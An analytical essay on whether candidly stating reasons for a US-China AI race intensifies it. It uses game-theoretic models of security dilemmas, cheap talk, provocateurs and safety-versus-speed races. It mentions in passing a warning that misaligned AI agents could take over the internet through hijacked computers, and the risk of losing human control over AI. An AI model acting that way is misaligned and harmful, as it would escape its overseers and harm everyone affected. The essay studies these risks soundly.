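# Would openly stating the reasons for racing on AI make the race worse?

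## What is being disclosed, to whom, and how it could matter

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI developers to slow down. He also warned in the essay of "grave danger" to his own country and everyone else if China took the lead in AI. Bauschard quotes and disputes this passage in *The Race to What?* (2026). Amodei concluded that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

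The disclosure concerns race reasoning, the argument that one must develop AI fast because a rival would otherwise get there first, with worse results. American officials and company heads have made this argument about China for several years. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that recommendation as one sign that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

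The policy is risky, and some of its defenders say so. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI developers and the societies that govern AI. If he is right, the people who will live with those choices have a strong claim to hear the reasons for them. But rivals hear the reasons too. An argument to American voters for staying ahead of China reaches Beijing within hours, and Chinese leaders who believe it may decide to speed up their own AI development.

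Candid disclosure here means publicly stating one's actual reasons for racing, including the doubts and the conditions for slowing down. Such a statement intensifies the race if it makes rivals move faster, spend more or take less care than they would have without it. It is hard to know what rivals would have done anyway. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before Washington restricted chip exports. If Chinese spending rises after an American speech, it might have risen anyway.

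### What a speaker can reveal, and who hears it

A leader who explains why he is racing can reveal his aims, his beliefs about the rival, his capabilities, and the conditions on which he would slow down. Anthropic's May paper discloses much of this. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to build and keep a lead over the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and thinks policymakers could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. It believes the CCP is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and would use the technology for repression at home and for military advantage. It puts American models at least several months ahead and cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

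A rival will use each of these differently. Clearly stated aims help him predict what the speaker will do next, but "lead" is not very clear. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. A Chinese planner who cannot answer those questions may have to prepare for the most ambitious reading.

Beliefs about the rival are the only disclosed item that the rival can correct from his own knowledge. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, an American who publicly states the opposite belief gives Beijing a chance to rebut it, but may also give Beijing a reason to start racing.

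Disclosures about capability can alarm people even when they include no argument. After Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared his side to people sharpening swords while the opponent mounts a machine gun. Anthropic quotes the remark as evidence that policymakers should act quickly.

Slogans nearly always leave out the conditions for slowing down. Those conditions are the part of a candid statement most likely to calm a rival, since they describe a world in which the speaker would stop. Amodei's condition does this only partly, because he ties the permissible slowdown to the size of the American lead, so a Chinese company that catches up removes the room for American caution. He also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and better protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic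 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Beijing would read this as an offer that the Americans will take care for as long as China stays behind.

The audiences also differ. A rival government sets budgets, export rules and military programmes, while rival companies decide when to release a model and how long to test it first. Some of those companies are American, including OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's essay by agreeing that the industry needs to pace itself. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies in both countries into releasing models without prudent safety measures, so competitors' beliefs about one another's progress directly affect how careful they are.

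The speaker's own public and government also hear the reasons for racing. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026) is a letter in The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, by a freelance policy adviser. The writer doubts that China will negotiate after hearing itself described as a grave danger, but worries at least as much about the West. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary hardened the public against cooperating with it on shared threats. The writer concedes that the study dealt with publics and not with the leaders who decide. Even so, it suggests that race talk could worsen a race without any reaction from Beijing, by making voters at home less willing to accept a deal.

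Speakers cannot count on every audience understanding what they meant. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) gives an example from 2022, when China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, said that his country would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. Americans took this as an escalation, but the Chinese maintain that he was restating existing policy. When a company chief speaks, listeners must also guess whether he speaks for anyone else. President Trump opposed calls to slow AI development in the same week that Amodei was setting out terms for slowing it.

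### Why race slogans are weak evidence

Much of the public talk about an AI race consists of slogans. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* discusses the advertisement alongside an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen named Chinese global domination as the greatest risk of AI. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites Reuters for Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins".

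Wang and Andreessen used the line about China to try to get something they wanted from Washington. A person in that position would use it whether or not he believed it, so a Chinese official who hears it learns little about American intentions except that the line is persuasive. The line also leaves out the doubts and conditions. If Beijing sped up after hearing a slogan, that wouldn't show that it would have sped up after reading a full statement of reasons. Equally, officials who are unconcerned by a newspaper advertisement might be seriously alarmed by a sober document with figures in it.

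Amodei's essay is more candid, since he states a condition and dwells on the dangers of his own industry's work. But it is not disinterested, because Anthropic supports chip restrictions that hold back Chinese competitors and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot check whether the reasons a leader gives are the ones he acts on, so candour is in practice a matter of degree, and a rival may discount even an honest statement.

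### One statement in three games

How a rival responds to statements depends on what it stands to gain or lose by racing. The best-known worry is the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. Acemoglu and Wolitzky trace the idea to John Herz and Herbert Butterfield around 1950 and to Robert Jervis in the 1970s. In their formal model, two ordinary governments prefer peace, but each fears that the other may be a "bad" type that acts aggressively whatever happens. If they mistrust each other enough, both act aggressively.

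A small example shows when this happens. Two sides each choose to race or hold back. Let *q* be the probability one side's leaders assign to the other side racing. A public statement affects those leaders' choice by changing *q*. The payoffs below are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Race alone | Both race | Racing is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
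| Game A | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | if *q* is above 1/3 |
| Game B | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | always |
| Game C | 4 | 0 | 5 | −5 | if *q* is below 1/6 |

In all three games, holding back yields 4 if the other side also holds back and 0 if it does not, so its expected value is 4(1 − *q*).

In Game A, racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 3 − *q*. Suppose leaders in Beijing put *q* at 0.2. Holding back is then worth 3.2 to them and racing 2.8, so they hold back. An American leader, who may have only his own voters in mind, now announces that his country must win, and Beijing's estimate of *q* rises to 0.4. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race, although they would still much prefer that nobody raced.

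Game B is the prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 5 − 3*q*, which is always 1 + *q* more than holding back. Each side therefore races whatever anyone says, so silence doesn't help, and both get 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both held back. But the advantage of racing grows with *q*, so a government that can choose how hard to race might still spend more after an alarming speech.

Game C is the game of chicken, in which a collision ruins both drivers. Racing is worth 5 − 10*q*. At *q* = 0.1, racing is worth 4 and holding back 3.6, so the side races. If a firm statement from the rival raises *q* to 0.3, racing is worth only 2 and holding back 2.8, so the statement deters the side from racing. A soothing statement, which would help in Game A, is dangerous in Game C because it makes racing alone more attractive to the hearer.

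Economists describe the difference in terms of strategic complements and substitutes. Racing is a complement if a rival's racing makes one's own more attractive, and a substitute if it makes it less attractive. To tell which applies, Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, compare fear with greed. Fear is what a side that holds back loses when the other races, which is 4 in all three games. Greed is what a side that races gains when the other holds back, which is 1 in Game A, 3 in Game B and 10 in Game C. Racing is a complement when fear is larger, as in Games A and B, and a substitute when greed is larger, as in Game C.

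Their model also shows how easily a race can start when neither side knows the other's payoffs. Each leader has a private cost of racing, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to a maximum *m*. Fear is *d* and greed is *μ*. Leaders whose cost is below *μ*, the hawks, race no matter what. Leaders with slightly higher costs would rather not race, but do so as a precaution because they might be facing a hawk. That gives leaders with still higher costs a reason to worry, and so on up the scale. If *m* is larger than *d*, the process stops at a cost of *μm* / (*m* − (*d* − *μ*)), and everyone below that point races. With *d* = 4, *μ* = 1 and *m* = 6, it stops at 2. One leader in six is a hawk, but one in three races, so half the racing comes from fear. If *m* is smaller than *d*, every leader races, even when hawks are very rare.

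A public statement of this kind is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds no one, though it may still change what the hearer believes. The hearer has an obvious reason to distrust a promise of restraint, because each side in Game A does better if the other holds back, whatever it plans to do itself. An aggressor and a peaceable government would therefore both make that promise.

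Baliga and Sjöström find a way around the objection. In their solution, very tough leaders and peaceable ones both send a conciliatory message, the peaceable because they mean it and the very tough because they hope to catch a trusting opponent. Leaders in between send an aggressive message because they most want to know what the other side will do, and aggression gets a predictable response. When both sides send aggressive messages, each learns that the other is not very tough, and neither attacks. When one message is aggressive and the other conciliatory, the result is conflict. Two conciliatory messages lead to peace unless one of the leaders is very tough. If very tough leaders are rare, exchanging these messages raises the chance of peace from zero to nearly one.

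So talk alone can matter a great deal, and harsh words need not lead to war. But it would be rash to draw advice for AI companies from this result. The two leaders in the model speak once, simultaneously, and only to each other, while an American executive addresses investors, senators and Beijing at once. Baliga and Sjöström also argue that a third-party provocateur can use cheap talk to deepen the fear between two governments. An executive who speaks for neither government might do the same unintentionally.

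The dispute over candour is partly about which of these games the United States and China are playing. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an earlier essay of Amodei's for ignoring the security dilemma and says that his hostility towards China makes a spiral more likely, which is an objection based on Game A. Game B better fits Anthropic's picture of a CCP that is set on leadership and began its chip programmes long before any American restriction. Rendall and colleagues speak of a security dilemma, but two of the dangers they describe, war and the loss of human control over AI, would make a shared race as ruinous as it is in Game C. They also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a leader who does not believe in the danger will not back down to avoid it. The effect of candour therefore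 depends on which game the hearer thinks he is in, and the two sides may disagree about that.

### Four positions

Some writers argue that openly stating the reasons for racing makes the race worse, because leaders who explain why they must win persuade their rivals that they must win too. Others reply that secrecy worsens it at least as much, because rivals who hear no reasons still notice the spending and assume the worst.

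Publicity is the principle that those who exercise power must state their reasons openly, or at least be able to. Its defenders think leaders owe the public their reasons even if hearing them makes rivals speed up. The political theorist Dennis Thompson takes a middle position, which he calls second-order publicity. He thinks a government may keep a policy or its reasons secret, so long as it decides openly, through an accountable process, what it may keep secret and on what terms.

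## The case that candour feeds the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. They observed that people increasingly described AI development as a race, sometimes in a military context but also more broadly. They thought that, between them, this narrative and a real race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance. A laboratory that believes it is in a race may shorten its testing even if no one is racing against it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, similarly argues that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely.

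Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership. They proposed describing the rush to build powerful AI in ways that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress.

This advice is awkward for a leader who sincerely accepts the case for racing. If he thinks a Chinese victory would be a disaster but speaks in public only of shared progress, he is hiding his reasons. He can follow the advice honestly only if he changes his mind.

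### A prophecy that could fulfil itself

Later writers go further and claim that talking about a race can create one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent view that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost exclusively in the West. The race that does exist is mostly between American companies.

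Rendall and colleagues offer some evidence that candour feeds the race. They do not yet see in AI the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of an AI race takes hold.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. A country that invests faster because it thinks it is in a race sets off a security dilemma, and each round of spending looks like proof that the race was real all along. Verity Harding, former head of global policy at the AI company DeepMind, makes the same argument in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as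 damaging*, calling the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a Chinese version of this argument in *Beyond the AI Race* (2026). Xiao argues that race language leads policymakers to read even defensive or precautionary steps as offensive, and that the resulting mistrust can reinforce itself. Xiao does not speak for the Chinese leadership, and many Chinese scholars would welcome a softer American policy for other reasons. The essay is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing will do, but it does confirm that Chinese specialists pay attention to race language.

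Most of these critics have slogans and lobbying in mind. Arbel and Tokson even argue that if American policymakers mean to win by permanently disabling China, they should say so openly and let the public debate it.

Yet the argument may apply even more strongly to candid statements. Suppose a chief executive admits that his technology could cause a catastrophe but says he will keep building it because of China. A Chinese official will find him more believable for admitting this, but also more alarming, because the official now knows that fear of a catastrophe will not stop the executive. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A rival who hears officials reason like this has less hope that a shared danger will restrain them.

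### What a rival government learns

A government that hears its rival's reasons for racing may conclude that the rival is more hostile or the prize bigger than it thought, or both. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, concentrates on the prize. American laboratories were telling Washington that the leader in AI would gain a decisive and perhaps irreversible advantage, and Werner points out that China could hear this too. If Chinese leaders accept that falling behind means permanent subjugation, they can try to catch up or try to stop AI development, for instance by disrupting production of advanced chips. Werner thinks they might even try to seize Taiwan.

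Beliefs about the prize can start a race even if the rival seems no more hostile. In Game A, the security dilemma described earlier, leaders in Beijing put the chance of American racing at 0.2 and held back, because racing was the better choice only above 1/3. That threshold assumed a payoff of 0 for holding back while the other side races. Suppose the leaders read American essays and are convinced that being left behind would be far worse, which lowers that payoff to, say, −4. The threshold falls to 1/7, so they race, even though their estimate is still 0.2.

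When a government expects more hostility, it also interprets accidents differently. Xiao gives the example of an AI system that malfunctions. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the malfunction was deliberate, and a government that expects hostility may take it for a coordinated attack. AI systems also act so fast that officials have little time to find out what happened.

There is little evidence that words alone have changed Beijing's policy. Werner describes a feedback loop in which China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and announced a $47.5 billion chip fund in May 2024. But these steps followed American tariffs and chip controls as well as American speeches, and losing access to the best chips was reason enough for China to make its own. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade.

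### What other companies infer

Companies care more about whether a technique works and how soon it will pay than about hostility. Arbel and Tokson's best example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024. Reasoning models do extra computation on a problem before they answer, and researchers had long suspected that this would produce new abilities. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked on a large scale, and they redirected their efforts towards it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind.

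OpenAI revealed a great deal here without stating any reasons for racing. Competitors could also test o1 themselves, so they learned more from it than they would from a speech. Still, a candid speech can give a similar hint. Competitors learn from Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents that a well-informed insider expects very powerful systems soon. They also need less persuading than a government does, since they are already competing. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real race is between American companies, candour may first make the race worse among companies in California.

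Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With so many projects, the least cautious one may determine what happens to everyone. So even if a frank warning makes ten laboratories more careful, it could do harm overall by convincing an eleventh that the prize is close.

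### What the speaker's own government does

Arguments for racing can also reach the rival through the speaker's own government. Werner calls the first step securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept measures they would otherwise reject. She considers competition with China essentially the only argument that now wins bipartisan support in the US for large government spending, which would explain why AI companies use it.

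The next step in the argument is that officials act on race talk. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Arbel and Tokson argue that governments and AI companies use the arms-race framing to limit regulation at home, and that the framing reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. Their evidence is mainly American, with some comparisons to China. They cite Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, who ordered the military to integrate AI into a range of its systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what its users intend. Arbel and Tokson also think that race talk gives companies that neglect safety a convenient excuse.

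Beijing can then observe the resulting budgets, military orders and repealed rules. It may have doubted whether an executive meant what he said, but these actions require sacrifices, so they are more convincing than talk. Chinese officials who want to respond by offering cooperation also face a harder task. As Xiao notes, when both sides describe their relationship as a race, anyone who proposes cooperation seems to be conceding an advantage.

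Candour matters less to this sequence than it first appears. A slogan persuades a senator at least as well as an essay does, and a private briefing may work better than either. A fully candid statement would also include the speaker's doubts, which give the senator reasons to keep the safety rules. Amodei argues in his essays for staying ahead of China, but people who want stricter regulation can quote those essays too.

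### How a third party can start a race by talking

It is still unclear why a rival would listen to an interested party who loses nothing by speaking. Baliga and Sjöström (2012) offer an answer in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. In the model described earlier, two leaders could calm each other by exchanging messages, but in this one only a third person speaks.

As before, leaders A and B each choose whether to race or hold back, and each privately knows his own cost of racing. The third person, whom Baliga and Sjöström call the extremist, lives in A's country or has influence there. If he is a hawk, they call him a provocateur. A provocateur shares A's interests except that he also enjoys it when A races, and everyone knows this. He wants A to race and B to hold back. As a political insider, he knows A's cost but not B's. He can make a public statement before the leaders choose.

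A learns nothing about himself from the statement, and both leaders already know what the provocateur wants. But B can learn about A from the provocateur's decision to speak. Provoking B makes B more likely to race, which is bad for the provocateur, so he does it only if it also gets A to race when A would otherwise have held back. If A is a hawk who will race anyway, or a dove who never will, the provocateur keeps quiet. So when B hears a provocation, B can infer that A was wavering and will now race. B then races too, unless racing would be very bad for him. A expects this and races out of fear, as B predicted.

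The earlier illustrative numbers, with fear at 4, greed at 1 and costs from 0 to 6, show roughly how large the effect is. Without a provocateur, each leader races if his cost is below 2. A provocateur in A's country speaks whenever A's cost is between about 2.1 and 3. A then races for certain, and B races two times in three. Over all possible costs, the chances change as follows.

| | No provocateur | Provocateur in A's country |
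|---|---|---|
| A races | 33% | 50% |
| B races | 33% | 42% |
| Both race | 11% | 23% |
| Both hold back | 44% | 31% |

Some of the damage happens when the provocateur is silent. B then knows that A is not one of the wavering leaders, who would have held back without a provocateur. Hawks make up a larger share of the leaders who remain, so B becomes a little more likely to race, and so does A. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue. Every type of leader in both countries would be better off without the provocateur, including hawks in A's country who agree with him.

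The leaders could escape by ignoring him, but both sides would have to do so, as Baliga says in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012). Neither can easily trust the other's promise to ignore him, and voters may punish a leader who seems weak. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis.

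All of this assumes that racing is a strategic complement. If it is a substitute, as in the game of chicken, anything that makes B more likely to race makes A more likely to back down. A provocateur does not want A to back down, so he would send B the most soothing message he could, whatever A was like. B would therefore learn nothing from the message, and hawkish talk would have no effect.

A dovish extremist, who always wants A to hold back, is in the opposite position. If racing is a complement, he would always send the calming message, so nobody learns anything from it. If racing is a substitute, he can influence events by publicly signalling that A will back down. A then backs down, but B becomes bolder, and Baliga and Sjöström cannot say whether peace becomes more likely overall.

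In the game where a hawk's alarm spreads, a known dove's reassurance has no effect, so the reassuring parts of a candid statement may not offset the alarming ones. But this result covers only third parties. Leaders who speak for themselves can still calm each other, because their words may reveal their own private costs.

### Does an AI executive fit the part?

Some executives closely resemble the provocateur. They don't make national policy, they speak in public, and everyone can see what they stand to gain. An executive who urges Washington to speed up and also wants to keep advanced chips from China has the provocateur's preferences, since he wants his own side to race and the other side to do less.

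Baliga and Sjöström think provocateurs are even more powerful when foreigners cannot tell their actions from those of the country's leaders. They cite American naval patrols sent into the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 with orders to provoke an attack. The North Vietnamese probably could not tell whether top US officials had approved the patrols. Werner finds a similar ambiguity in a 2024 article by Altman, who repeatedly used "we" to mean both himself and the United States. A reader in Beijing might reasonably wonder whether the article was a company's sales pitch or a statement of American policy.

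The executive is less like the provocateur in what he reveals. A provocation carries information only because the provocateur speaks when his leader is wavering and keeps quiet otherwise. But AI companies made the China argument under President Biden, and Transformer finds the largest of them making it constantly under Trump, so Beijing can't learn anything about either president from hearing it. Trump has also said publicly that he means to win, so Beijing hardly needs an executive's statements to judge how hawkish he is. And an executive who misreads his president can fail badly. Baliga and Sjöström note that when tensions are low, a poorly informed provocateur may get the rival to race while his own government still holds back.

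Amodei fits the role of provocateur least well. A provocateur wants his own country to race whatever the rival does, while Amodei wants American developers to slow down as far as their lead allows. His essay is hawkish about China and dovish about pacing, and no player in the model sends such a mixed message. He can also do more than talk, because he runs Anthropic, one of the companies in question. Beijing can compare what he says with what the company builds and how long it spends on testing.

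The model therefore gives only limited support to the case against candour. It explains how a hawkish lobbyist could make two frightened governments race, even if everyone knew he was a lobbyist, but it does not show that an honest account of mixed motives would do the same.

### What if racing is not a complement?

The provocateur has no power when racing is a substitute, meaning that each side backs down if it expects the other to race. Baliga and Sjöström show that he also loses his influence if the leaders see a large chance that B will back down when provoked, though he keeps it if the chance is small. They add that people disagreed throughout the Cold War about whether toughness made the Soviet Union retreat or become more aggressive. American and Chinese officials have at least as much reason to be unsure how the other side would respond to racing on AI.

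The objection does not refute the argument about the prize. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a leader's net gain from racing is *μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*q*, where *μ* is greed, *c* his cost, *d* fear and *q* the chance that the other side races. A statement that raises *q* makes racing more attractive only if *d* is larger than *μ*, the condition for racing to be a complement. But a statement that raises *μ* or *d* makes racing more attractive whichever of the two is larger, as long as *q* is between 0 and 1. So if American leaders explain that the winner will dominate the world, a Chinese leader has more reason to race even in the game of chicken. American determination may still deter him, and which effect is stronger depends on how much he believes each part of the message.

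Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a purely selfish country or company, and that the behaviour of people who say they are racing does not settle the matter. If she is right, a leader who persuades his rival to race has led him into a mistake. This makes the prophecy more worrying in one way, since the race would depend on little besides persuasion. But it also suggests that an American leader could do some good by publicly explaining his doubts about whether winning is worth it.

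### What if Beijing already assumes the worst?

Chinese officials had reason to suspect a race before American leaders said much about one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes an account by reporters who spoke privately to senior Biden officials. Those officials were unusually blunt that they weighed every move and risk with the aim of keeping China from getting ahead in AI. China felt the effects of the resulting policy whatever the officials said in public. If Chinese leaders concluded long ago that America was racing, they would learn little from a candid essay in 2026.

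Those who think candour is dangerous can reply that Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem to be racing. If Chinese leaders assumed the worst about American intentions, believed that superintelligence was a decisive prize and saw racing as the best response to a racing rival, they would presumably be racing by now. If they aren't, they must doubt at least one of these things, and a sober, well-informed American statement is more likely than a slogan to persuade them of it.

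This answer depends on the evidence that China is holding back. Rendall and colleagues limit their judgment to China's public conduct, and they cite an October 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. If China is already racing quietly, its leaders would learn little from an American explanation of why America is racing.

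## The case that secrecy feeds it at least as much

If a leader keeps his reasons for racing secret, his rival can still look for them. Officials in Beijing can count American data centres, read chip companies' accounts and feel the effects of export controls, and they will settle on some explanation for what they see. People who think secrecy is at least as dangerous as candour argue that a rival who hears no reasons will assume bad ones. They add that silence hides little, because chip purchases and export controls already reveal the aim of racing. They also point out that a candid statement can include the terms on which the speaker would slow down.

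### What silence leaves a rival to guess

A country's actions show that it is trying to race more clearly than they show why. Washington might restrict chip exports to keep AI out of Chinese weapons, to protect American companies, to buy time for safety research or to keep China permanently weak. All four purposes could lead to much the same export rules. A cautious Chinese planner will prepare for the last one, because preparing needlessly would waste some money, but wrongly assuming a milder purpose could do his country far more harm.

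The effect of a statement therefore depends on what the rival already believes. In Game A, Beijing races if it thinks the chance that America will race is above 1/3. Suppose American spending and chip controls have raised Beijing's estimate to 0.5. Beijing will then race if Washington says nothing. A believable statement that lowered the estimate to 0.3 would lead Beijing to hold back, since holding back would then be worth 2.8 and racing 2.7.

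Reasons are also hard to keep secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies in the United States and China. One of the most common events was the theft of algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The evidence comes only from the recollections of the people who ran the games, and players may steal more freely than real governments do. Still, a government that can steal model weights can probably steal a strategy memo too. It would then read the reasons without the reassurance that the writer might have added for a foreign reader.

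Silence is not a reliable sign of harsh aims, which weakens the claim that rivals assume the worst. It would be reliable if leaders with modest aims always said so, and only they could. But a leader with harsh aims would also claim modest ones, so Beijing has less reason to be alarmed when a leader says nothing. Governments also keep quiet about many of their plans out of habit, as Chinese officials know from their own work.

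### Knowing who is ahead

Most of the formal work on secrecy in technology races is about capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has a random research capability *x* between 0 and a maximum, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

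A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely. The number *η* is enmity, or how much a side loses if its rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, a safe victory for the rival is as bad as a disaster. The probability that the first state wins is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where *m* now stands for decisiveness, or how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win.

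Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, the private case, each state knows only its own. In the third, the public case, each state knows its own and its rival's.

The public case has a simple solution only when decisiveness is unlimited. The leader's safety is then min(1, gap/enmity), where the gap is the difference between the two capabilities. At an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety of 0.5, while a gap of 0.09 gives only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

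The formula comes from the laggard's temptation to overtake. With a gap of 0.45 and the leader's safety at 0.5, the laggard can win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.05. It would then win safely about one time in twenty, which is worth 0.05. If it lets the leader win, it has a one-half chance of receiving 0.1, which is also worth 0.05, so overtaking gains it nothing. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would reduce its safety enough to win.

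When capabilities are private, the leader cannot adjust its safety to the size of its lead, because it does not know how far ahead it is. With unlimited decisiveness, each state's safety equals its own capability divided by 1 + *η*, up to a maximum of 1, where *η* is enmity. If enmity is 0.9 and both states have a capability of 0.7, each chooses a safety of 0.37 while ignorant of the other's capability. If they discover that they are level, both cut safety to zero. If their capabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.2, openness raises the leader's safety from 0.47 to 0.78, because the leader learns that it has room to be careful. Revealing capabilities therefore makes a lopsided race safer and a close one more dangerous.

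Luck makes a close race less dangerous, because if a small lead barely changes the odds of winning, a state gains little by cutting corners, even when it knows its rival is level. Solving the model for two equal states in the public case gives a safety of 2/(*mη*), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, this gives the following values.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety chosen by two equal rivals |
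|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |

The main finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues is that public information is safer than private information except when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer when decisiveness (*m*) rises above 6.

They also find that states are never worse off when they don't know even their own capability, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to gamble. But this finding is little help in deciding whether to keep quiet, because governments have at least a rough idea of how good their own laboratories are, so secrecy would put them in the private case.

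Using an older model, however, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that the danger grows as competing teams learn more about each other. They assumed that the best-performing team always wins, which amounts to unlimited decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same effect when decisiveness and enmity are both high, but the effect reverses once luck plays a large enough part.

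How decisive the AI race is therefore matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb and other past races but do not test it statistically. If Amodei is right that AI could become catastrophically dangerous within a year, the race may already be decisive enough that publishing capabilities does harm. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can lead states to cut corners needlessly. An executive who says a few months' lead will settle everything encourages his rivals to think the race is decisive, whether or not it is.

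### From capabilities to motives

Neither model covers the disclosure of motives, because each side already knows how much the other would lose by coming second. The only secret is how capable each side is, and no one in the models decides whether to disclose it. The results therefore cannot settle whether a leader should publish his reasons for racing. They apply directly only to the information about capability that often accompanies those reasons, such as Anthropic's estimate in May that American models were at least several months ahead.

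Motives can enter the model through enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity can arise because states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would badly damage a state's security. People who argue for racing usually claim both. Stating these reasons publicly might raise the enmity that both sides perceive, though this is an inference from the model and not one of its results. With capabilities unchanged and a gap of 0.45 between them, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the leader's safety from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 50%.

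The danger here comes mostly from the laggard's fear of losing, because the leader cuts corners only to stay ahead. If America is ahead, a speech that makes Beijing more afraid of losing could make American laboratories less careful, even if it makes Americans no more afraid of China.

By the same arithmetic, candour can also increase safety. If chip controls have already brought Beijing's enmity to 0.9, and a statement of limited aims lowers it to 0.6, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.75. To have this effect, the statement would need to explain how the winner would treat the loser, which a slogan about winning does not do. The people who ran Intelligence Rising came to think that a good outcome depends critically on an agreement that protects the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments.

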